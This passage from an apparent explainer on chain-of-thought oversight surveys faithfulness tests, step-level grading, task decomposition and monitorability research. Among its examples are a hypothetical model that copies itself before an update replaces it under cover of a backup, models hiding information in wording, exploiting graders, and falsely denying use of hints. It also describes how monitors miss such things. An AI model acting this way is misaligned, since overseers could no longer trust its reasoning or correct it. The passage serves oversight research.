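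### How far the results reach

An experiment on one model can't show whether the ranking depends on that model's training. A reasoning model might rely more heavily on its chain of thought than this one did, or rely on it in ways that planted mistakes don't reveal. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the full comparison on a reasoning model.

Multiple-choice questions limit the conclusions too. On the two collections with only "Yes" and "No" as choices, a model that follows corrupted reasoning can still give its original answer by luck. The list of choices also makes a question easier to split, and the model often wrote one subquestion per choice and worked by elimination. Someone summarizing a novel or writing a program has no such list. The questions were also short and mostly about general knowledge, so an isolated solver usually needed no documents. Isolation is likely to hurt performance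 more when a solver needs to understand part of a long report.

These tests measure how the answer responds to changes in the text. They don't observe the model's internal computation, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues say that better tools could change their conclusions. Their figures for planted mistakes also average over every position in the reasoning. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) notes that tests of a chain as a whole don't show how much the model relies on each step, which an overseer would need to know to decide which steps to check most carefully.

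Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DAIS*, trained small language models on subquestions and answers taken from a larger model's chains of thought. They compared training examples that included the relevant earlier answers with examples that left them out. Leaving them out lowered average accuracy on all four test sets, by 3 to 10 percentage points. The models trained without earlier answers did slightly worse than models trained on final answers alone.

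The training examples in *DAIS* always contained the original question and sometimes lacked the earlier answers. Factored decomposition does the reverse, hiding the original question but copying the earlier answers into any subquestion that needs them. The experiment therefore doesn't test factored decomposition, but it supports the narrower point that a subtask should include any earlier answer it depends on. It provides no evidence about faithfulness, since the trained models answered directly, without writing any subquestions.

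### Two meanings of "chain-of-thought decomposition"

The AI Safety Atlas uses "chain-of-thought decomposition" to mean ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. In Radhakrishnan and colleagues' study, the term refers only to the method with explicit subquestions and answers in one context. A reader of both could easily attribute that method's results to ordinary chain of thought. They might conclude, for example, that a planted mistake changes the answer 28.7% of the time, when the figure for ordinary chain of thought is 9.6%. They might also think ordinary chain of thought was worse at resisting a user's suggestion than it was.

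### Agents that hand subtasks to separate calls

Splitting work between model calls is now one way to build agents, systems in which a model uses tools such as web search over many steps to complete a task. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that manages everyday requests of this kind, such as researching a topic and making a slide deck based on the research. Zheng and colleagues point out that an agent working through such a request in one long context may forget an early formatting instruction, or lose evidence it found on the web by the time it edits the file.

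OneDayAgent first splits the request into an ordered list of up to six subtasks. For each one, the model repeatedly reasons, uses a tool and reads the result until it submits a short answer. Another step then combines the answers and files into a finished product. A verifier compares the product with the original request, and if something is missing or inconsistent, the program has the model repair that part instead of starting again.

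What the program carries forward between subtasks is closer to least-to-most prompting than to factored decomposition:

- It keeps the original request, the answers to earlier subtasks, and pointers to the files they produced.
- It drops the detailed record of how the model reached those answers, including most of the tool results and intermediate reasoning.

The pointers serve the same purpose as in Ought's design for human workers. Within a subtask, the program also shortens long web pages to a summary and an extract from the beginning. If the context still gets too full, it replaces older parts of the exchange with the model's summary of them, but keeps the original request and the latest steps.

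Zheng and colleagues tested the system on 104 tasks, with another language model as the judge. They also ran versions without the splitting, the final check, or both:

| Version | Score (0 to 1) | Average minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.771 | 27.6 |
| Splitting only | 0.804 | 38.1 |
| Final check only | 0.804 | 29.7 |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 |

Checking the finished product helped just as much as splitting the task did, and added about a fifth as much time. The version with only the final check also beat the full system on 17 of the 104 tasks. All four versions used the same memory system, because the agent couldn't finish its tasks without one, so the comparison doesn't show whether passing on more or less of the record would have worked better.

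OneDayAgent limits the context mainly so that the model can finish long tasks, and it doesn't test whether the model's written reasoning is faithful. Every subtask can see the original request, so a misleading remark from the user could influence all of them, as in an ordinary chain of thought. But the verifier can see the request too, so it can detect when a formatting instruction has been lost.

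A human overseer can also see more than the model does if the developer saves the full record. Zheng and colleagues published the records of their runs, including steps that later subtasks never received. If the model misreads a web page in the first subtask, later subtasks receive the mistaken answer, but a person can go back to the step where the error began. That step is usually part of a long cycle of reasoning and tool use in one context, so the overseer still has to read a chain of thought after finding the right subtask.

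## What externalized reasoning means and why it is limited to chain-of-thought

In its broad sense, "externalized reasoning" means any reasoning a model writes out in steps on the way to an answer, whether in one long chain of thought or in a tree of isolated calls. An overseer can read the steps in either case. In its narrow sense, the term means chain-of-thought reasoning only. The broad sense is older, and the AI Safety Atlas adopted the narrow one for a single section of one chapter.

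### Lanham's proposal

CeSIA credits the idea of overseeing externalized reasoning to Tamera Lanham, who proposed it as a research direction in 2022. Lanham defined externalized reasoning as a prompting strategy in which a language model reads a question, produces reasoning steps, and then gives its answer. This definition fixes the order of the text but doesn't require all of it to be in one context.

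Lanham's examples included chain-of-thought prompting and scratchpads, which both keep everything in one context. In a scratchpad, a model writes down the intermediate results of a calculation, such as the carried digits in a long addition. She also listed selection-inference, a method from Creswell and colleagues that splits the reasoning between calls. One call picks out facts, and another, which isn't given the question, draws a conclusion from them. Lanham expected later methods to differ from those of 2022 and hoped her ideas would apply to any that were similar enough.

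At the time, researchers mostly valued written reasoning steps because they raised scores on maths and logic tests. Lanham suggested also using the steps to oversee models. This would work only under certain conditions, mainly that the written reasoning produced the answer and left out nothing important.

Much of the proposal covers how to meet those conditions. Researchers would need tests of whether written reasoning is authentic. Lanham pointed out that a tester can edit the reasoning as well as read it, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues later did this by planting mistakes. Developers would also need models that pass the tests. One of her ideas was to give a model fewer layers, so that it could do fewer sequential steps internally and would have to write more down. Another was to train a second model to guess the answer from the first model's internal states while the first was still reasoning,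 and to train the first model to make this harder.

With such a model, automatic tools could scan the reasoning before the system acted on it. Suppose a model that manages a company's servers writes that it should copy itself elsewhere before an update replaces it. The copy command might look like a routine backup, but a tool that scans the reasoning could block it and raise an alarm. Developers could also use RLHF to reward the model for reasoning that people approve of. Lanham warned that this might teach the model to disguise its reasoning instead of changing it.

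John Wentworth objected that an AI could do enormous damage without ever reasoning about it. People have driven many species to extinction by changing their environment for other purposes, without planning to harm them. An overseer who reads the AI's reasoning would find nothing to disapprove of, and would have to predict the damage without its help. Lanham replied that she was trying to catch only reasoning that people would reject, and that AI could still go wrong in other ways even if the research succeeded completely. She narrowed her claim but did not answer the objection, which also applies to a tree of isolated calls, where nobody examines a side effect unless someone thinks to ask about it.

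### Ought's version

Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought replied that his organization was making a similar bet. He wrote that, in Lanham's terms, Ought was also building externalized reasoners and wanted their results to be at least as good as those of systems trained end to end.

The main difference he saw was end-to-end optimization, in which developers score the final answer and adjust everything that led to it, including any written reasoning. Nobody has to judge the steps, so if a model scores better with steps that mislead a reader, training favours those steps. Ought avoided optimizing reasoning this way, while Lanham's proposal left the option open.

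Ought used factored cognition, with individual steps that don't share the larger context. Stuhlmüller's reasons were that isolating the steps is a way to ensure that the written reasoning is complete and causes the conclusion, and that it scales to more complex tasks than a chain of thought that a model can only keep adding to.

Isolation records everything that passes between calls but not what happens inside them, so it doesn't fully enforce completeness. In the arithmetic example, the call that multiplies 17 by 24 may return 408 without any working, and the overseer won't know how it got the answer. Splitting the multiplication into smaller calls would show more of the work, but each call would still do some of it unseen.

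Isolation and end-to-end optimization are also separate choices. A developer could train a tree of isolated calls only on the final answer, and the subquestions might shift towards whatever improves the score. Uesato and colleagues, by contrast, supervised individual steps in solutions that models wrote in a single context. Ought's approach combines isolation with avoiding end-to-end optimization, so its success wouldn't by itself show which of the two an overseer needs.

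Others in the same discussion also used the broad sense. One commenter suggested that selection-inference might make long stretches of motivated reasoning less likely because it spreads reasoning over several contexts. Another treated externalized reasoning and factored cognition as having the same main problem, which is that requiring readable intermediate steps may make a system less capable, so developers who don't require them could overtake those who do.

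### The passage in the Atlas

CeSIA's Atlas section on externalized reasoning oversight first describes the approach broadly, as getting models to "think out loud" so that they reveal their reasoning in natural language before outputting an action or decision.

The narrowing comes a few paragraphs later, in answer to the question of how the approach relates to task decomposition. CeSIA makes four statements in a row:

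1. Chain-of-thought decomposition is "the primary way that researchers currently approach externalized reasoning oversight".
2. Task decomposition means breaking a complex task into simpler subtasks that solvers can handle independently.
3. Chain-of-thought decomposition is a technique within task decomposition, aimed at improving a model's reasoning and opening it to oversight.
4. "For the rest of this section", externalized reasoning oversight refers to chain-of-thought reasoning.

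(By "chain-of-thought decomposition", CeSIA means ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, unlike Radhakrishnan and colleagues.)

Calling chain of thought the primary way implies that there are others, and "currently" ties the claim to practice in 2024. The fourth statement is a convention about wording, which would be unnecessary if the term already meant only chain-of-thought reasoning. CeSIA covers externalized reasoning oversight and procedural cloning in separate, consecutive sections, so the convention probably applies only to the first.

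Strictly speaking, the convention applies to externalized reasoning *oversight*, which is something an overseer does, whereas a chain of thought is a text. CeSIA uses the two interchangeably, later writing that models do better at reasoning tasks "when we use ERO (CoT prompting)", where ERO stands for externalized reasoning oversight. But the experiments it cites for this, by Wei and colleagues, measured the effect of the prompt. The model would have solved the problem about the cafeteria's apples whether or not anyone planned to inspect its steps.

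CeSIA's treatment of procedural cloning is also odd because it uses "chain of thought" more broadly than most researchers do, shortly after narrowing "externalized reasoning" to chain of thought. In procedural cloning, a model learns to imitate an expert's intermediate steps as well as the expert's final choice. A model learning to find its way through a maze, for example, may reproduce the steps of a search algorithm before choosing a move. CeSIA describes this as an extension of imitation learning that uses chain of thought, although the steps of a search algorithm don't have to be sentences.

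Elsewhere, the book does not limit the term to chain of thought. In the chapter's introduction, Grey and Segerie write of "ERO techniques like chain-of-thought", which treats chain of thought as one example among others. The book's overview, by Grey, Segerie and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Atlas*, also discusses externalized reasoning oversight without restricting it to chain of thought. It is unclear whether any later edition of the chapter changes the passage.

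The third statement, which classifies chain of thought as task decomposition, follows earlier teaching material. The 2023 course unit *Task decomposition for scalable oversight* included a reading on chain of thought alongside readings on iterated amplification, book summaries and least-to-most prompting. This classification doesn't require narrowing "externalized reasoning", because a category can contain more than one technique.

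### Possible reasons for the restriction

The text gives only two reasons for limiting externalized reasoning to chain of thought, which are that most researchers were using it and that the limit was meant as a convention for one section. These reasons justify a textbook's focus on chain of thought for a few pages, but they don't support a general claim that externalized reasoning is chain-of-thought reasoning.

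CeSIA doesn't state its other reasons, so they have to be inferred from the rest of the chapter. An obvious one is that an earlier section already covers factored cognition, with a diagram of how Ought broke a research question about the antibiotic azithromycin into simpler and simpler subquestions, and covering it again under process oversight would have been repetitive. This probably explains part of the choice, but selection-inference, one of Lanham's original examples, appears in neither the section on factored cognition nor the one on externalized reasoning.

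The evidence may also have influenced the choice to focus on chains of thought. The tests that CeSIA reports all alter one continuous text, by cutting it short, planting a mistake in it, rewording it, or replacing it with dots. It's clear what it means to cut a chain after its third step, but in a tree the third call to finish may belong to a different branch from the second, and the answer may not depend on either. The tests are a reason for a textbook to concentrate on chains of thought, but not a decisive one, because Radhakrishnan and colleagues had already applied two of them, cutting and planted mistakes, to factored decomposition in 2023, before the chapter's date.

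The best reason for limiting the term to chain-of-thought is that splitting a task need not reveal how anyone solved its parts. In the earlier example of a book summary that takes 241 calls, an overseer could read all 241 outputs without finding any explanation of why the model kept some events and dropped others. Task decomposition concerns how people or programs divide up the work, while externalized reasoning concerns what a model writes down while doing it. This is a good argument against calling every decomposition externalized reasoning, but not for excluding decompositions in which the model does write out its reasoning, such as the isolated call in Radhakrishnan and colleagues' prompt that goes through the numbers below 5 to count the primes.

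### What the narrow sense leaves out

The restriction does make the section easier to follow, because every test in it concerns the same kind of text and readers don't have to wonder each time whether a finding also applies to a tree of calls.

Limiting externalized reasoning to chain-of-thought excludes some of the methods most relevant to the section's main concern. CeSIA wants externalized reasoning to be causally responsible for the conclusion, and spends much of the section on how a chain of thought can fail to be. Isolation can secure part of that causal role by design. A reader who learns about externalized reasoning only from this section will learn how to test for the problem, but not that a developer can sometimes limit it in advance.

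Readers may also mistake problems with chain of thought for problems with task decomposition. CeSIA warns in a heading that externalized reasoning oversight "might only be reliable for smaller models", on the grounds that more capable models tend to rely less on what they write. This warning is about chain of thought, since the convention limits externalized reasoning to that. But CeSIA has just described chain of thought as a technique within task decomposition, so a reader who forgets the convention could conclude that decomposition stops working as models improve.

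A capable model can ignore its chain of thought because the question is still in its context. But when task decomposition gives a model call only "408 + 456", greater capability doesn't make it easier for the model to ignore those numbers.

Other faults also apply to decomposition. CeSIA discusses the possibility that a model hides information in its word choice or punctuation. A model could do this in a subanswer too, although a short one has less room for it. Wentworth's objection about unconsidered side effects applies as well. Whether a fault applies to decomposition depends on whether it comes from the shared context or from relying on written text at all. The narrow sense of "externalized reasoning" makes that question harder to notice.

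Using "externalized reasoning" to mean only chain-of-thought is also redundant, because "chain-of-thought reasoning" already means that, and written reasoning in general has no equally familiar name.

### How recent papers use the term

Research from 2025 and 2026 uses both senses. In his 2025 talk, Korbak uses "externalize" to mean writing reasoning in a chain of thought, and *A transformer architecture alteration to incentivise externalised reasoning* (2026) does the same. It presents a training method that lets a model stop before the last layer and rewards it for using less computation on each token. The aim is to push complex reasoning into a readable chain of thought. The method, which the paper calls a proof of concept, resembles Lanham's idea of using fewer layers, except that the model can vary the number from token to token.

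*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest broad definition. Under it, a system externalizes its reasoning when it shows the steps towards its answer in a form that others can inspect, check or reuse. The steps may be words, symbols or a record of the tools the system used. The paper explicitly doesn't limit the definition to chains of thought in natural language, so the record of an agent's web searches could count.

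They are stricter about what counts as reasoning. On their account, reasoning is a kind of search. A system starts from an input x and moves through a series of states:

- s₁ = f₁(x)
- s₂ = f₂(s₁), and so on, up to sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁)

The system stops at the first state that meets a condition H(x, sₖ). Besides taking several steps, it has to choose each one, and decide when to stop, based on what it has found so far. Ought's workers do this when they read one answer before deciding what to ask next.

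Some chains of thought don't meet this standard. Nwadike and colleagues give an example of a question that needs no search, also used by Wei and colleagues, which asks where Sammy should go to find people. The association between "people" and "populated areas" is enough to pick the right answer. A model can still write a chain of thought about Sammy, and under the Atlas convention that chain is externalized reasoning, even though the question doesn't require reasoning in Nwadike and colleagues' sense.

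*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that a model's hidden states usually explain its reasoning better than the text it writes. It allows that written steps may explain more in settings that force a model to use explicit decomposition, "externalized intermediate states" or tool plans that people can inspect. "Externalized" here means something more demanding than an ordinary chain of thought, which nothing forces the model to use.

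*Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) uses a custom tool to induce commercial models to "externalize" intermediate reasoning, because the companies hide the models' original chains of thought. "Externalized" reasoning here therefore means text outside the original chain. A reader who assumed the narrow sense might think the researchers had recovered the original chain.

Some classifications don't use the term "externalized reasoning" and list chain of thought separately. MAIA's course does this, and so does *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty ways to govern AI systems while they are in use. Ansari gives chain-of-thought monitorability its own entry on the grounds that researchers have come to treat it as a distinct tool. These few works can't show which sense of "externalized reasoning" is more common, but they do show that a reader can't safely assume the narrow sense.

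### Where the two senses disagree

The table applies both senses to an ordinary chain of thought and five other cases. The last column shows whether each case is a task decomposition, which is a separate question.

| Case | Broad sense | Narrow sense | Task decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | Yes | Yes | To a degree, without isolation |
| Tree of isolated calls | Yes, if the calls write out reasoning or pass on intermediate steps | Only for chains of thought inside single calls | Yes |
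| Messages between agents | Only if they contain steps | Only if an agent forwards its chain of thought | Only if the agents have different subtasks |
| Provider's summary of a hidden chain of thought | No, but the hidden chain is | No, but the hidden chain is | No |
| Reasoning in internal activations | No | No | Not one an overseer can read |
| Book summary built from chapter summaries | Borderline | No | Yes |

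Messages between agents are hard to classify because they can contain very different things. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) compares several kinds of message from one model to another. In one condition, the receiver gets only the sender's answer, which isn't externalized reasoning in either sense. In another, it gets the full response the sender wrote after thinking, which may explain how the sender reached its answer but doesn't include the thinking itself. Two other methods send text along with numerical data from the sender's internal states, and someone reading the text wouldn't see those numbers.

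Even when every message is readable, an overseer may have trouble putting them together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the planning behind a decision may be spread over many agents' contexts, so no single log contains the full chain of reasoning. Ought avoided this by recording every call in one tree. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, lists communication between agents and chain of thought as separate "oversight surfaces", along with internal activations and external actions. The separation is useful even if both kinds of text count as externalized reasoning, because an overseer may have access to only one.

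A company that hides a model's chain of thought from users may still be able to read it, in which case its own overseers can examine the reasoning. Users who get a summary instead are reading a text that the model didn't use to reach its answer. The summary might be accurate, but it could also leave out the one step that would have worried a reader. Neither definition of externalized reasoning mentions who can read it, but an overseer needs to know whether they are reading the chain of thought or a summary of it.

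*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) studies "latent chain-of-thought", in which a model carries its intermediate steps forward as internal states instead of writing them as words. Despite the name, this reasoning isn't externalized, because the steps aren't written. Even so, the paper finds that latent reasoning is not always less monitorable than written reasoning, and that the difference depends on the task and the monitor.

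The book summary is the hardest example to classify. Anyone can inspect the chapter summaries, which is part of what Nwadike and colleagues require. But a fixed program decides which chapters to summarize and when to merge the summaries, and nothing the model writes about chapter 3 changes which step comes next. So the procedure isn't reasoning by their definition, even though its steps are observable. It would be reasoning if the model reached the poisoning in chapter 20 and went back to check who had refused sugar in chapter 3, because that step would depend on what it had just read.

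## What an overseer can learn from a chain of thought

During training, an overseer can grade each step in a chain of thought on whether it is right, and reward the model for good steps. They can also read the steps for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to deceive a user, without letting what they find affect the model's reward. When reading for misbehaviour, they want to know what produced the model's answer or action, and the chain may not show this even if every statement in it is true.

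### Grading the steps

Research on grading began with mathematics, where people can mostly agree on whether a step is right. Uesato and colleagues compared two ways of training a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. In outcome-based training, the model started from five worked examples, wrote its own solutions, and learned from those with the right final answer. In process-based training, it learned to imitate full solutions written by people.

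Each trained model then wrote 96 solutions to every test problem. The researchers picked one of the 96 by a majority vote on the final answer or with a reward model, a second model that scores solutions. They trained one reward model on whether final answers were right and another on human judgments of 9,856 individual steps. Finally, annotators looked for bad steps in solutions that had reached the right answer.

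| Training | How the researchers picked a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a bad step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process-based | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome-based | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Process-based | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process-based | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

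The two kinds of training produced nearly the same share of right answers, but more of those answers had bad reasoning after outcome-based training. The last column is noisy because annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if a step counted as bad only when both annotators marked it, and 31.7% if one was enough.

The reward model trained on answers did surprisingly well at catching bad steps. Its scores matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a bad step seldom leads to the right answer.

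Their comparison left open whether grading steps could also produce more right answers. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), with a stronger model (GPT-4 before any RLHF), harder problems (the MATH dataset), and about 80 times as many step labels. People marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative step in each solution. The researchers mostly gave them solutions that the current reward model rated highly despite a wrong final answer, since the reward model must have missed a mistake in each one.

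The reward model trained on these labels estimates the probability pᵢ that step i is correct. Its score for a solution of n steps is the probability that all of them are:

score = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

Multiplying ten step scores of 0.99 gives a solution score of about 0.90. If one of the ten drops to 0.2, the solution score falls to about 0.18, so a single doubtful step is enough to give the whole solution a low score.

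Using this score to choose among many solutions to each problem gave the right answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, the step-trained reward model picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained model and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two models had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller ones on identical sets, using the large step-trained model in place of human graders. Step supervision again gave better results at every training set size. They think Uesato and colleagues found similar results for both methods because Uesato's team had so few step labels.

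Lightman and colleagues used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Their results show that step labels produce a better reward model. They don't show what happens when a model is trained to score well on it, which is an important limitation for oversight.

### Why reasoning models mostly learn from answers

Developers of reasoning models didn't generally follow this route. They reward the final answer instead, so nobody has to say which steps were good (Schulz, 2025, *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*).

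Cost is one reason to avoid step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls human labels for steps reliable but expensive and hard to scale. Outside mathematics, it may also be unclear what counts as a correct step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that when an agent takes a series of actions, people often have to estimate the value of one action from the final outcome. A step label made this way is partly an outcome label.

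The other reason is that a model can learn to exploit its grader. A program that compares a final number with the right one is hard to exploit, but a reward model is a language model trained on imperfect labels. According to *VeriGate* (2026), models trained directly on step graders' scores can exploit the graders' quirks to earn higher scores without reasoning better.

Some recent methods try to check steps without these drawbacks. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* replaces the learned grader with programmatic checks on each step, which works where steps have a formal structure that a program can test. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* trains a model to judge whether whole solutions are right and rewards only the final verdict, in the expectation that step-checking will improve as a by-product. The reasoning is that if a solution's success depends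 on whether its steps are valid, a judge that has to think to reach the right verdict must think about the steps. Uesato and colleagues had noticed something similar in their answer-trained reward model. The method has the same weakness as theirs, since a solution can succeed despite a bad step, as the one about face masks did with its "2 days in a day".

### Three conditions for relying on written reasoning

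Reading a chain for signs of misbehaviour makes different demands on it. CeSIA lists three conditions that externalized reasoning has to meet before an overseer can rely on it:

- It is causally responsible: the reasoning leads to the conclusion and doesn't merely justify it afterwards.
- It is complete: no critical step is missing.
- It is straightforward: it contains no hidden messages or deceptive encoding.

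Suppose a company asks a model which of two suppliers to use, and the model recommends the more expensive one on grounds of quality. If the model would have recommended that supplier no matter what it wrote about quality, the reasoning isn't causally responsible for the recommendation. If quality affected the recommendation but so did an instruction hidden in the supplier's brochure, and the chain of thought never mentions that instruction, the reasoning is incomplete. If the model's wording carries information that the model uses later but no reader would notice, the reasoning isn't straightforward.

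A chain can meet one condition and fail another, so an overseer who tests for one learns little about the others. For example, the supplier's hidden instruction might lead the model to write an argument about quality and then base its recommendation on that argument. Deleting the argument would change the recommendation, but an overseer who read it wouldn't learn about the instruction.

### Four tests of faithfulness

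Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested these worries experimentally in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They mostly used a 175-billion-parameter RLHF-trained model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging four sentences each. The researchers then interfered with the chains in four ways.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also used the first two tests, cutting the chain short and planting a mistake. In one example, the answer clearly depended on the text. In the question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly worked out that 24% of 30% is 7.2%. When the researchers planted a mistake by changing 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the choices, and picked 4.67%.

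In the third test, another model reworded the beginning of the chain, and the original model continued from the new wording. Accuracy should have dropped if the original phrasing had carried a hidden code. The rewording model couldn't see the question, so it couldn't add help of its own. In the fourth test, the researchers replaced the whole chain with rows of dots, much as Wei and colleagues had, to see whether the extra computation alone would help.

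The table gives results for the cutting and mistake tests. The sensitivity scores are again roughly the average share of answers that changed, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Questions | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Sensitivity to cutting | Sensitivity to mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic exam (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
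| Exams in many subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Harder school science (ARC Challenge) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Easier school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model relied heavily on its chain of thought for algebra and hardly at all for easy science. The degree of reliance didn't match how much the chain improved accuracy. On the logic exam, the chain often changed the answer but improved accuracy by only about one point. An overseer therefore can't tell from a rise in accuracy whether the model is using what it writes.

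Rewording the chain made almost no difference to accuracy, which is evidence against a hidden code in the phrasing. Replacing the chain with dots didn't improve accuracy at all. Both results come from one 2023 model, and the result about dots now looks weaker, since Schulz cites later work in which models did benefit from meaningless filler.

### Bigger models and easier questions

Lanham and colleagues also measured how often a chain of thought changed the answer a model would have given without one, and compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight sets of questions, the chain changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of the one with 175 billion. On addition problems of controlled difficulty, larger models also changed their answers less often, and models of any given size changed theirs less often on easier sums. CeSIA's warning that externalized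 reasoning may be reliable only for smaller models is based on this finding.

This measure depends on how accurate the model already is without a chain, so it's easy to read too much into it. On the easier science questions, the large model was right 96% of the time with or without a chain. Two sets of answers that are each 96% right must agree on at least 92% of the questions, so the chain could change at most about 8% of the answers, however closely the model followed it. On the algebra problems, where the model was right only 28% of the time without a chain, the chain could change far more of the answers.

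A low score can mean that the model ignored its reasoning or that it didn't need any. The chain may still be true, just as a person who knows at once that 7 × 8 is 56 can still correctly explain why.

Lanham and colleagues suggest that, when faithful reasoning matters, developers choose a model weak enough to need its chain of thought. Few developers will want to give up their best model for this. But people also give better models harder work, and a model working near the limit of its ability is more likely to need written steps, as it would for any long series of dependent operations. Dangerous tasks that are easy for the model are more worrying, because it may not need written steps to do them.

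### Influences the chain doesn't mention

None of the four tests would reliably catch the instruction hidden in the supplier's brochure. For that, researchers add a known influence to the question and check whether the chain mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with worked examples that pushed a model towards a particular answer. As Lanham and colleagues summarize the results, the model gave the answer the examples favoured, while its chain explained the choice in some other way and never referred to them. (Radhakrishnan and colleagues' tests with suggested answers work similarly.)

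Turpin and colleagues designed their cases to mislead the model, so their results show that a chain can omit a decisive influence, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. They also studied models prompted to write chains. It was reasonable to hope that reasoning models, which depend more on their chains, would mention such influences more often.

Reasoning models' chains of thought are, to some extent, more faithful than those of ordinary models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention the cues that influenced their answers significantly more often than ordinary models do. The difference held for several types of cue, and after an adjustment for chains that mention a cue without having used it. The paper tentatively suggests that training on rule-based rewards encourages faithful reasoning.

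But *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), as evidence that a plausible chain can omit or misrepresent what drove the answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier findings in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in a question, although their answers showed that they had used one. An overseer who searched those chains for the word "hint" would have found a false denial.

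Some researchers think this kind of test is too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It takes chains that fail the hint test and replaces each one with three dots. Let y be the model's answer to the hinted question with its chain, and y′ its answer with the dots instead:

- If y′ ≠ y, the chain counts as faithful by this measure.
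- If y′ = y, it counts as unfaithful.

A change from y to y′ shows that the chain affected the answer, while the hint test measures whether the chain is complete. Suppose a professor's supposed opinion leads a model to look for arguments for option C, and those arguments then settle its answer. If the chain includes the arguments but omits the opinion, it passes the dots test and fails the hint test. An overseer could check the arguments but couldn't tell from the chain whether somebody had manipulated the model.

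### Faithful to whom, and readable by whom

Most of this research measures faithfulness, the degree to which written reasoning reflects the computation behind the answer. Overseers often care more about monitorability, the degree to which they can detect a given behaviour by reading. Li and colleagues argue that evidence for one is not evidence for the other, and separate four properties that people tend to run together:

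| Property | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Somebody outside can see the reasoning | The provider hides or compresses it |
| Faithfulness | The text reflects the internal computation | The text is incomplete or written after the fact |
| Localizability | Researchers can find a compact part of the model that controls the behaviour | The computation is spread out, or the method misses it |
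| Monitorability | A given monitor detects the behaviour better than a simple baseline | The information is there, but the monitor can't use it |

A monitor is an overseer, human or AI, that reads a chain of thought for signs of a particular behaviour. Visibility depends on what is disclosed, faithfulness on how the text relates to the model, and monitorability on who is reading. A chain of thought about an obscure flaw in a program could be monitorable for a security expert but not for anyone else.

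In their first case study, Li and colleagues look for a monitoring failure unrelated to faithfulness. They had DeepSeek-14B, an openly available reasoning model, analyse 200 pieces of code for security flaws, and found a direction in the model's internal activity associated with identifying a flaw. Suppressing this direction changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing random directions changed it in between 5 and 11. This is modest evidence that something the chain of thought describes also plays a part in the model's computation.

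A jury of three OpenAI models was then given the code, the chain, the model's answer and a reference answer, and judged whether the analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. Their verdicts exactly matched the human labels 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched 53% of the time. They labelled only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses from the three models being judged as incorrect.

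In one case, the jury accepted an analysis that was coherent but rested on a technical mistake. According to the analysis, null characters inside a string would make a function underestimate the string's length, so that a later copy would overflow the space set aside for it. In fact, the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character, so the overflow can't happen that way.

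A human expert with the same materials agreed moderately well with the original human labels, so the materials were of some use. The jury couldn't judge what it already had, and longer or more explicit reasoning wouldn't have helped. This suggests that a monitor's failure shouldn't always be blamed on the chain of thought. Li and colleagues expect newer models, such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, to make better monitors.

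### When a monitor succeeds without the chain

The second case study points to the opposite conclusion. Li and colleagues gave the same model 398 exam questions, with and without a claim that an expert favoured a wrong option. With the claim, the model chose that option 112 times. In 48 of those cases it had answered correctly without the claim, so the claim plausibly changed its answer. On a balanced set of 22 cases, an AI monitor identified every answer that had changed.

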